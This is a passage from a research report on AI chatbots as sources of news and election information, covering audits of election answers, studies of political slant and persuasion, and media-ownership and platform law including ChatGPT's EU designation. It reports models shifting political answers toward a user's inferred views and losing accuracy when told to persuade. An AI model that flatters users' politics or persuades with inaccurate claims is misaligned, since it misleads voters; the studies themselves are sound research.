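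Publishers could make AI answers worse by blocking access to their work, but only if many did so together. The Reuters Institute describes a proposal by former Google executive Madhav Chinnappa for a "Nato for News", in which publishers would bargain collectively. Joint blocking would most affect answers that rely on local reporting and investigations, because there may be no other source.

Licensing has the opposite effect, because it gives chatbots current reporting and makes them more useful for news. OpenAI has agreements with the *Guardian*, Schibsted and Axios, and Amazon has one with *The New York Times*. But only 20% of the executives in the Reuters Institute survey expected substantial income from such deals, while 49% expected a minor contribution and 20% expected none. If the payments stay small, publishers will have less reason to keep supplying chatbots that reduce their traffic.

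AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, could increase AI's role in ways that surveys miss. Simon found that 67% of people in nine countries hadn't used one in the past week, while 14% had used one for a real task and 13% had only experimented. If an agent prepared a news briefing every morning, someone who now asks AI about the news occasionally would get news from it daily. An agent could also read dozens of pages to book a trip or compare insurance policies, and the user might not think of this as getting information from AI.

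Price is a further uncertainty, since most people use AI without paying. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, argues that use of AI Mode is growing faster than the revenue from it. Google's search revenue was still growing, by 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*) and by 17% in the second, according to Pichai's July remarks. If AI answers bring in less than pages of links, Google could fill them with advertising or show them less often. Charging users would probably hurt standalone chatbots more than search engines, because a search company can fund its AI answers with advertising on the rest of the page.

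## Audits of AI answers and experiments on persuasion

AI's growing reach would matter less if companies' models had different political leanings, or if their answers rarely changed people's minds. Most tests find that leading models lean left, but researchers haven't established how strongly this affects ordinary answers. A model instructed to persuade can shift opinions by several points in about ten minutes. The main experiment on people using a chatbot to look things up found that they learn about as much as they would from a web search.

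### How model values enter an answer

Model values are the trained dispositions that determine what a model includes, leaves out, recommends or refuses. They differ from mistakes. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found that Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the US midterms as November 4, 2026, a day late. A voter who relied on that date could miss the election, but the error doesn't reflect a political view.

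A model's choice of sources can favor someone even when every fact it states is correct. Muse Spark was the only one of the six models in that audit that tended to cite social media, mainly Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Models also have less material to draw on for candidates who publish little, and Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit the more vocal candidates.

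The framing of an AI answer can mislead even when the answer states nothing false. In a 2024 test, Claude called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia "a complex political issue" without mentioning that several official reviews had upheld Joe Biden's win there, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* A reader could have thought the result was still in doubt. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes similar later failures in which chatbots got the facts right but made conspiracy theories seem more legitimate.

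Omissions are harder to notice. If six people are running and a chatbot lists four, each statement in the list may be true, but the voter never learns about the other two.

Models also differ in which questions they refuse to answer. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that before the 2024 British election, Gemini often declined to answer election questions that ChatGPT answered. Before the US midterms, McQue (2026) found in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that other chatbots even recommend candidates. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favor certain parties when people ask whom to vote for.

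### Election questions

Audits of election answers in 2026 produced failure rates from 0% to 90%, mainly because they counted different things as failures.

*AI and Elections*, from the States United Democracy Center, tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions in late 2025 and again in early 2026. The questions covered registration, voting locations, election dates, voting by mail, candidates and the counting of results. In the first round, 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained factual errors; in the second, none did. But many correct answers were incomplete, and the chatbots didn't consistently send voters to their state's official election website.

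De la Fuente and her colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, used a stricter standard. In June 2026, they asked six models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish. Analysts compared the replies with full answers compiled from official sources, and marked a reply incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

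The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, including elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports the results.

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A factual error | 0% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or inaccurate information | 12% |
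| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | The same, or an incomplete answer | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

The first two audits conflict less than they seem to. States United tested only OpenAI's and Google's products, and these companies' models did best in the audit by De la Fuente and colleagues, with 89% and 84% of English answers accurate and complete. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes outdated answers more likely. They asked each model each question only once, so the small differences among the bottom four mean little.

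About half of Forum AI's election answers seem to have failed without a factual error. Deciding whether an answer is biased or poorly sourced takes more judgment from the reviewer than checking whether a deadline is correct, so the 90% failure rate is less certain than the 36% factual error rate.

The largest audit covers 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races on seven platforms, including Google's AI Overviews. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* reports large differences in accuracy between platforms and between English and Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues also found a language gap, with 55% of Spanish answers accurate and complete, compared with 71% of English answers from the same products.

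The factual accuracy of AI answers has probably improved since 2024, when testers rated about half of answers to election questions inaccurate, according to Proof News. As factual errors become rarer, omissions and framing make up a larger share of what can mislead voters. Model values also influence these failings the most.

### News answers

The largest audit of news answers found more problems with sources than with facts. In June and July 2025, staff at 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers from four AI assistants for a project by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. The EBU (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, defined as something that could materially mislead the user. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

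Google's Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Gemini's good result on election questions a year later may reflect improvement, but the reviewers also applied different standards.

Public broadcasters compete for audiences with the AI assistants they audited, so they have an interest in the result. They are also well placed to tell when an answer misrepresents their reporting. But their audit measured journalistic quality, and high error rates don't show that answers favour any political party.

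There doesn't seem to have been a newer round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in July 2026. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a series of benchmark reports that could provide more regular measurements. The first is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

### The dispute over measuring political slant

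Most evidence that AI leans left comes from questionnaires designed for people. The Political Compass Test, for example, uses how strongly someone agrees with 62 statements to place them on an economic scale and a social one. Researchers give a model the same statements and require it to choose one of the listed answers, which makes models easy to compare with one another and with the public.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) repeated three such tests on six leading models: the Political Compass, 25 questions that Pew uses to sort Americans into political types, and 1,540 Pew survey questions for which Republicans' and Democrats' answers are available. The models leaned left on all three. But when the person asking identified as a conservative Republican, the models' answers to the same questions shifted considerably.

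The paper concludes that these audits partly measure how a model adapts to the person it assumes is asking. That is a good reason to doubt that a model has one fixed political position. But the models still leaned left when users revealed nothing about themselves, and many people first use a chatbot that way.

If answers mainly followed each user's politics, AI would reinforce people's existing views instead of moving everyone in the same direction. Researchers at MIT are studying how answers to election questions vary between users. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

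The format of a test can also affect a model's score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) examines how a model's position on the Political Compass changes with the language, the instructions and the layout of the answers. It suggests that the smallest models may score near the center because they barely respond to what the statements say. Random answers would also produce a score near the center.

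A more basic objection is that people rarely ask chatbots to agree or disagree with political statements. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' requests in political conversations were for information, writing or work with documents. For these users, a questionnaire score matters only if it predicts how the model summarizes a bill or explains a tax. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) likewise argues that a list of political questions can't represent a real exchange.

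Some researchers therefore study complete answers. The same paper describes a Stanford study in which more than 10,000 Republicans and Democrats judged 24 models, and people saw all 24 as leaning liberal. These ratings measure how answers look to users, and a correct answer can look slanted to someone whose party disputes the fact.

Comparing answers with other texts relies less on users' impressions. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research that found AI-written text more similar to the language of Democratic members of Congress than to that of Republicans. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) places each answer on a five-point scale between a left-wing and a right-wing text. The result depends on how extreme those two texts are, so a moderate answer may seem closer to the left if the right-wing text is more extreme.

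Researchers can use parliamentary votes to test models for political bias instead of writing their own questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, 2026) compares models' votes on motions with those of real parties, using 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. The method still forces models to choose an answer, but it identifies the parties a model agrees with instead of giving it a vague label such as "left".

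The evidence for a left lean is fairly strong because several different methods have found it. The size of the lean in ordinary answers remains uncertain, and there is little reason to think that a Political Compass score measures it.

### Whether different companies' models lean the same way

The six models tested with the three questionnaires all leaned left, and so did the 24 in the Stanford study, including models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Switching to another company's chatbot may therefore do little to balance the first one's slant.

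Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, may be an exception. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, Forum AI's audit found that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present facts in a way that favored the left, while Grok tended to favor the right. If other tests confirm this, language models don't inevitably lean left, and a company can train one to lean another way.

Models can also agree because the facts are clear. De la Fuente and colleagues included questions containing false or misleading election claims, such as claims about noncitizen voting or tampering with voter rolls. All six models, including Grok, usually refuted them, and none endorsed more than 4%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. A shared tendency to reject false claims isn't a political slant,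 even if one party's supporters believe those claims more often.

Models that agree in overall direction may still leave out different things. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots can use quite different sources when answering questions about the same news events. A voter who asks two chatbots will learn about more candidates than a voter who asks one, but only if the chatbots omit different candidates. An audit could measure this by asking every major chatbot the same ordinary questions and counting how often they omit the same things.

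### Models with instructions to persuade

Two large studies from 2025 show that AI can change political opinions when researchers instruct it to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) draws on 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with one of 19 AI models for an average of nine minutes.

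Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, in a study published in *Nature*. They ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. The Canadian experiment had about 1,500 participants and the Polish one about 2,100, according to Scientific American. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the results.

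*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

| Experiment | Subject | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK policy issues | 9.4 points |
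| Lin and colleagues, US | Harris or Trump | 2–3 points |
| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts | Psychedelic drugs | 10 points or more |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | UK policy issues | about 13 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, debaters | UK policy issues | 8.3 points |

Support for a candidate can shift by three points without any voter changing sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 23 will still vote for the opponent. In the 2026 experiments, however, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some of those who switched were probably close to the middle and might have changed their answer anyway.

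People are probably easier to persuade on subjects they know less about. Nearly every American had an opinion of Trump before the experiment, but few had studied the Massachusetts proposal. If so, AI would have the most influence on ballot measures and on the minor races for which some voters already rely on chatbots.

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the shift caused by GPT-4o remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the US election experiment, which would be about one point of a three-point shift.

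AI persuades mainly by giving people a lot of information quickly. In the 2026 experiments, its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. In the 2025 study, adapting arguments to a person's views and background added only about half a point.

The prompts that made models most persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling another model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. The inaccuracies may therefore be a side effect of making so many claims rather than what convinces people.

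Earlier experiments found smaller advantages for conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports that written messages alone changed people's views in three experiments with 4,829 participants. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive or personalized messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was about three points more persuasive than a 200-word message, a difference that smaller studies could easily miss.

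An ordinary update can also make a model more persuasive. In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two were the same size. The share of its claims that were accurate was also about 13 percentage points lower. OpenAI's later training must explain most of the difference in persuasiveness, but nothing suggests that the company was trying to make the model better at political persuasion.

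### Models that simply answer questions

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are using a model that hasn't been instructed to change their minds, and the UK AI Security Institute tested this kind of use. Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 UK residents to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person researched two of these subjects, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a model from Mistral.

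Chatbot users and search users both became better at telling true statements from false ones. Researching a subject widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02 points. Chatbot users finished about 10% sooner, averaging 18 minutes compared with 20.

The experiment found no difference between search and chatbots, but it didn't prove that they are equally good. The uncertainty ranged from 0.09 points in favor of search to 0.13 in favor of chatbots, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat only differences below 0.05 as negligible. Chatbots could therefore be noticeably better than search or somewhat worse.

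Looking up information also moved people towards progressive views, by 0.23 points on the same scale, and the shift was about equal with chatbots and search engines. It may therefore come from the facts or from the material available online, rather than from values that companies trained into their models. A left-leaning change in opinion also doesn't prove that an answer was slanted, since learning accurate information about climate change, for example, could make someone favor climate policies.

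In a second experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to persuade users towards a randomly chosen side or to flatter their existing views. Neither instruction measurably changed what people learned. This result does not necessarily contradict the persuasion studies, because shifts in opposite directions would mostly cancel out in the average. The experiment is better evidence about factual knowledge than about whether a model can push people towards one side.

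Answering and persuading overlap because both rely on factual claims. The average conversation in the 2025 persuasion study contained 5.6 checkable claims. Xu and colleagues counted about 13 in the average AI Overview, though the two teams may have counted differently. An overview isn't meant to argue for a position, but it could persuade in much the same way if its selection of facts favored one side.

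### Paid participants and everyday users

In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon doubts that these experimental effects would be as large in real elections. Researchers paid people to talk to the models, whereas political messages outside an experiment compete for scarce attention, and people avoid or discount sources they disagree with. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, add that the large effects many people predicted for the 2024 elections didn't happen. But 2024 is weak evidence about the future, because only 3% of people in the six-country surveys used AI for news each week.

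An experiment supports the claim that people discount sources they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. Distrust protects people from a slanted chatbot only if they notice the slant. In the 2024 British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 62% of those who had used chatbots for political information considered them politically neutral.

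In the main persuasion experiments, researchers assigned the political subject, but outside the laboratory people choose what to ask, and most of their political requests are practical. Users also shape the answers. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who, if assigned to the same chatbot, would have very different conversations with it. Random assignment can show that access to a persuasive chatbot changed opinions, but not which parts of the conversation changed them. The average result may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on people who choose their own questions.

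These objections are strong reasons not to assume that a ten-point shift in an experiment would carry over directly to voters. They are weaker reasons to dismiss small effects that build up over time, because the main experiments involved only one or a few short conversations. A person who uses AI search every day may see hundreds of answers on public affairs in a year, without being paid to read them.

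Slightly slanted answers could matter through repetition. Suppose each one moves someone by 0.1 points, too little for most experiments to detect, and 40% of the effect remains after a month. If the effects add up and fade at a steady rate, one such answer a week would eventually keep the person about 0.5 points from their original position, and one a day would keep them about 3.3 points away.

The 0.1 is only an assumption, and the effects may not add up. A tenth answer that makes the same point should change people's opinions less than the first, and other sources will often argue the opposite. To test whether the effects add up, researchers could randomly give consenting people assistants that select slightly different facts, and measure their opinions at intervals over several months. Hackenburg's team followed up with people after a month, but this measured how long the effect of one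 exposure lasts, not the effect of repeated exposure to similar answers.

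## Audience thresholds in media and platform law

Lawmakers have set audience thresholds for media companies ranging from about 1% of the population to 39% of households. Companies that pass the low thresholds must disclose how their service works or assess its risks, while the high thresholds limit what a company may own. ChatGPT has passed both of the low thresholds described here, and the European Union formally applied one of them to it in August 2026. The ownership limits don't apply to AI services.

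### The American cap on television reach

In the United States, one company's television stations may reach at most 39% of households with a television. This counts every such household in a station's market, even if no one in the household watches the station. An owner that exceeds the cap by buying a station has two years to get back under it.

The 39% cap was a political compromise. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 set the cap at 35%. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, voted to raise it to 45%, and in January 2004 Congress set it at 39% in a spending law. Viacom and News Corporation had already passed 35% through mergers, and the 39% cap let both keep all their stations. The cap therefore reflects what two companies owned more than any finding about when an owner has too much influence.

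The FCC also counts only half the households in a market if the station uses a UHF channel, a discount that dates from when those signals were harder to receive. An owner with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of households and still comply. The cap's future has been in doubt since 2025, when the FCC asked for comments on changing it. That year Nexstar, the largest owner of local stations, agreed to buy its rival Tegna and said the deal would extend its reach to 80% of households.

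The cap measures where people could watch, so if the FCC counted Google and ChatGPT the same way, each would reach nearly every home with an internet connection. AI search summaries would exceed the 39% cap even if the FCC counted actual use, since 77% of US adults come across them at least sometimes. Neither comparison has any legal effect, because the cap applies only to owners of broadcast licenses.

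### Germany's limit on audience share

Under the Interstate Media Treaty, which the German states adopted in 2020, regulators presume that a private company has "predominant power of opinion" if its channels account for 30% of all television viewing over a year. The threshold falls to 25% if the company also dominates a related media market, or if its activities in television and related markets together give it as much influence as a 30% share would.

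A company above the threshold can't get a license for another channel or buy into one. It must also reduce its influence, for example by selling stakes or giving airtime to independent producers. These duties apply even if the company grew only by attracting viewers. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1981 that legislators must act before one group dominates opinion, because such dominance is hard to reverse.

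The states introduced the 30% figure in the late 1990s, when they replaced limits on ownership stakes with a limit on audience share. Neither of the two large private television groups of the time, Kirch and Bertelsmann, exceeded 30%, which probably helps to explain the choice. Legislators in the United States also set their limit where it wouldn't force existing companies to shrink.

A German case shows how hard it is to combine different media in a single measure. In 2006 the commission that monitors media concentration blocked the newspaper publisher Axel Springer from buying the television group ProSiebenSat.1, which had about 22% of viewing. The commission converted Springer's newspapers, magazines and websites into equivalent television shares and reached a total of about 42%. German courts later ruled the decision unlawful. A regulator who wanted to add AI answers to such a total would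 need another conversion rate, and would have weaker evidence for it than the commission had for newspapers.

Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, far below the 30% threshold. This is the closest available measure, but a rule like Germany's would require AI's share of the time people spend on news, which no survey records.

### Britain's test without a fixed number

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, British ministers can intervene in a media merger without showing that the companies exceed a particular share of the audience. A minister can ask the communications regulator, Ofcom, whether the merger would leave too few independent owners or too narrow a range of views, and can then block it or impose conditions. Other thresholds, based mainly on turnover and market share, determine which mergers qualify for review.

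Ofcom considers which news sources are available, how many people use them, how many sources each person uses and how much influence the sources have. To calculate the share of references, one of its main measures, Ofcom asks people which news sources they use and how often, then divides the mentions of one source, weighted by frequency, by the mentions of all sources. People who follow the news heavily therefore count for more, whereas Prat's attention share gives each person the same weight.

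Ofcom calculates the share for both the outlet people name and the company that produces its news. ITN, for example, makes the news programs on several competing channels, so its share as a producer is larger than that of any one program.

In 2012 Ofcom advised the government against setting an absolute limit on anyone's share of the news market, so a merger can fail the test at a fairly low share. In 2018 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that 21st Century Fox's plan to take full control of Sky would harm the range of voices in British news. The BBC's share of references was far larger than the combined share of Sky and the Murdoch family's newspapers, but the CMA was concerned about how much influence the family would have over news and politics, which the share alone doesn't measure.

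The Reuters Institute's survey of 48 markets allows a rough estimate of this measure for AI. Weekly reach for news was 54% for social and video networks, 52% for television, 51% for news websites and 10% for chatbots. If each user counts as one reference, chatbots have 10 of 167 references, or 6%. Including newspapers and radio would lower that figure, as would weighting by frequency if people use chatbots less often than other sources. Counting AI search summaries as a source would raise it. Several companies share the 6%.

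Even a high share triggers the British test only if the company takes part in a merger. A chatbot company that gains its audience by improving its own product could become the leading source of news without any minister having the power to ask Ofcom for a report under the test.

### Disclosure at one million users

The same German treaty has a much lower threshold for media intermediaries, such as search engines and social networks, that select and present other people's journalism. Its rules for intermediaries apply to those that average at least one million users a month in Germany, about 1.2% of the population. The threshold is mainly meant to spare small services the cost of compliance.

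An intermediary above the threshold must explain in plain terms how it selects and ranks content, and which criteria matter most. If it strongly influences whether people find journalism, it also must not systematically disadvantage particular outlets without good reason. There is no limit on how large it can grow.

ChatGPT almost certainly has the one million users in Germany needed to qualify. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026. If they were spread evenly by population, about 34 million would be in Germany. The number would fall below one million only if Germans used the feature at less than a thirtieth of the EU's average rate.

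It is less clear whether ChatGPT is a media intermediary, which the treaty defines as a service that presents other people's journalism without combining it into an overall offering of its own. A list of links fits that definition well, but an answer that merges five articles into three paragraphs may not.

### The EU's line of 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The adopted text from the Council of the EU calls this number an "operational threshold" and describes it as a significant share of the population, equal to 10%. The stated reason for the extra duties is that the risks from services above this threshold may have a disproportionate effect on society. The text doesn't derive the 10% from evidence about influence. If the EU's population changes by at least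 5%, the Commission must adjust the number to keep it at 10%.

People count as users if they view information on a service at least once a month, even if they never click or register, so someone who sees a Google results page is a user of Google Search. People who encounter a platform's content only through links on another service don't count as users of that platform. By the same logic, someone who reads a Reddit comment quoted in an AI answer probably wouldn't count as a Reddit user, even if much of their knowledge came from Reddit.

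Every year, a service above the threshold must assess the risks that its design and use create. It must do so again before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, which include harm to media pluralism, public debate, elections and public health. The company must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

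These duties don't limit who may own a service or how large it may become, and they don't require political neutrality. A company could conclude that its model leans to one side, explain why it considers the risk small and still comply, unless the auditors or the Commission disagreed.

### How ChatGPT became a search engine in EU law

The audience for ChatGPT's search feature grew from a quarter of the threshold to more than four times it in about two years. The first two counts below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third from Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and the fourth from Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). The shares assume an EU population of 450 million.

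| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 2% |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 9% |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 27% |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 35% |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 41% |

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, as it reported in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that it was the first generative AI service to come under these rules. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, at least fifteen months after ChatGPT's search feature passed the threshold. When a service can triple its audience between one count and the next, a law that requires a six-month average and then a formal decision will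 apply long after the service has reached a large audience.

The delay came mostly from a dispute about how to classify ChatGPT. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and its drafters had lists of results in mind. Verfassungsblog argued that a service which combines what it finds into an answer does the same job and should count as a search engine. The Commission reached the same conclusion but called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", because it can also answer without searching.

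Classing ChatGPT as a platform could have created a different problem. The law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The Next Web points out that giving a chatbot this status would suggest that its answers are other people's content, which OpenAI merely hosts.

It is unclear how far the designation covers answers that don't involve a web search. The Next Web, drawing on Politico's reporting, gives the example of a voter using ChatGPT. The new duties should cover a request to list the candidates in a local election, but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine read the Act more broadly. They argue that the chat function could be one of the "related systems" that a service's risk assessment must include. They add that a model's training affects the answers its search feature gives, so OpenAI may have to examine the model even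 if the chat function is not a related system.

The broader reading seems more practical, because the same model produces both kinds of answer and a user can move between them within one conversation. If the narrower reading prevails, the strictest rules would not cover the use most likely to affect a vote directly. These analyses appeared in the days after the designation, before the Commission had published its full decision.

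The figure of 185.6 million measures monthly reach for searches on any subject, so it far exceeds the number of people who get news from ChatGPT. It also leaves out people whose conversations never involve a search, so it undercounts ChatGPT's users.

### AI answers inside Google Search

Google's AI Overviews are covered as part of Google Search, so they didn't have to meet a separate audience threshold. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023) lists Search among the first services the Commission designated, in April 2023, before AI Overviews existed. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports the Commission's view that the Act can cover large AI models built into a designated service. Google therefore has to include its AI answers in the risk assessment for Search.

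Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, is using the Act's data access rules to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. If it obtains records of what people did after each AI answer, the study could also provide figures on clicks, which surveys measure poorly.

The United Kingdom has regulated Google's AI answers through competition law, which doesn't use an audience threshold. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can regulate a company if it finds that the company has large and lasting power in a digital market and a strategically important position there. The CMA made this finding about Google's general search services in October 2025. The finding allows the CMA to set rules for how Google behaves, but it doesn't mean that Google has broken the law.

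Under the June 2026 order on publishers' content, described in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers refuse the use of their pages for training its AI models, fine-tuning them, or grounding, which means retrieving a page and writing an answer from it. For AI answers in search, publishers must be able to make this choice page by page. Google also can't lower a publisher's ranking in ordinary results for opting out. Without that protection, a publisher might have had to accept AI Overviews to remain visible in Google.

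The CMA added fine-tuning after publishers warned that Google could otherwise use it to get around an opt-out. Several publishers also wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA said it had not seen a convincing case for controls more detailed than those it had ordered.

The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to credit its sources with clear links and to give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI answers. Those figures could help publishers measure how much of their audience stops at the AI answer. The public may learn less, because Google has to publish its compliance reports but not necessarily each publisher's data.

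The effects may extend beyond Britain, since Google will make the opt-out available worldwide (Stan, 2026, *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*). The CMA has also ordered Google to rank ordinary search results objectively (Saran, 2026, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*). A further proposal, on users' choice of search service, was still under review in late October (CMA, 2026, *Google’s general search services*).

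These measures address bargaining power and the visibility of sources, and they could narrow the range of sources behind an AI answer. If the publishers with the most original reporting opt out, Google can still write an answer from the remaining sources. The CMA expects publishers to use the threat of opting out to negotiate payment, in which case most may stay. Readers have no part in those negotiations, and the order does not cover the political slant of an answer.

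### Which thresholds AI has crossed

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | Closest AI figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rules for intermediaries | Monthly users | 1 million | About 34 million for ChatGPT search, if use is even across the EU | Crossed, but the definition may not fit |
| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly users | 45 million | 185.6 million for ChatGPT search | Crossed and applied |
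| German television limit | Share of viewing | 30% | 1% call AI their main news source | Not crossed, and doesn't apply to AI |
| US television cap | Households in a station's market | 39% | 77% of adults see AI search summaries at least sometimes | Higher figure, but doesn't apply to AI |
| UK merger test | Range of owners and views | None | About 6% of news references for all chatbots | No threshold to cross |

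AI services have crossed only thresholds that count users. AI plays a small role in news by the measures closest to influence, such as audience share and share of references. The American comparison also combines every search engine that shows AI summaries, but the cap applies to each owner separately.

The thresholds measure different things, monthly users in the EU and share of television viewing in Germany, so they can't be placed on a single scale of concern. Ten percent of the population using a service once a month could account for well under 1% of what people read, while 30% of all television viewing takes up a large part of many people's evenings. Using the EU's 10% as the point at which AI becomes a public matter is therefore a much weaker test than using Germany's 30%.

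### Rules for outlets and rules for carriers

Media law has traditionally divided companies into outlets, which are responsible for what they publish, and carriers, which pass on what others publish. An AI intermediary resembles both because it passes on facts from other people in wording it generates itself. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam quoted by The Next Web, describes ChatGPT as partly a search engine, partly a platform and partly something close to a publisher of its own content. The Digital Services Act has no category for that last role.

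Rules about ranking don't cover much of what shapes an AI answer. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews didn't appear among the first-page results for the same search. A full account of how Google ranks pages would therefore not explain where many of its AI answers come from, and it would explain even less about why the model included one fact from a page and left out another.

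Ofcom's share of references has a similar problem. If a chatbot summarizes a BBC report, the person may name the chatbot, the BBC or both. Ofcom could credit the BBC as the producer, as it credits ITN for the programs it makes. But ITN's journalists decide what goes into those programs, while the BBC has no say in which parts of its report the chatbot repeats. Crediting the BBC would leave AI's influence out of the figures, and crediting only the chatbot would hide its dependence on the BBC.

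Duties to assess risk seem to fit AI better than the other rules, because they cover the design of a service and don't depend on who wrote the content. A regulator could ask OpenAI how it tested for omissions in election answers without first deciding whether ChatGPT is a publisher. But the company makes the first judgment about its own model, and the Act sets no standard for how much slant is too much.

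The EU's separate AI Act doesn't clearly fill this gap. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, which The Next Web reports include large-scale manipulation, biological weapons and loss of control over models. Large-scale manipulation could cover a model that people deliberately use to manipulate voters, but probably not a small, unintended slant repeated across millions of ordinary answers.

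## At what share a model's values become a public matter

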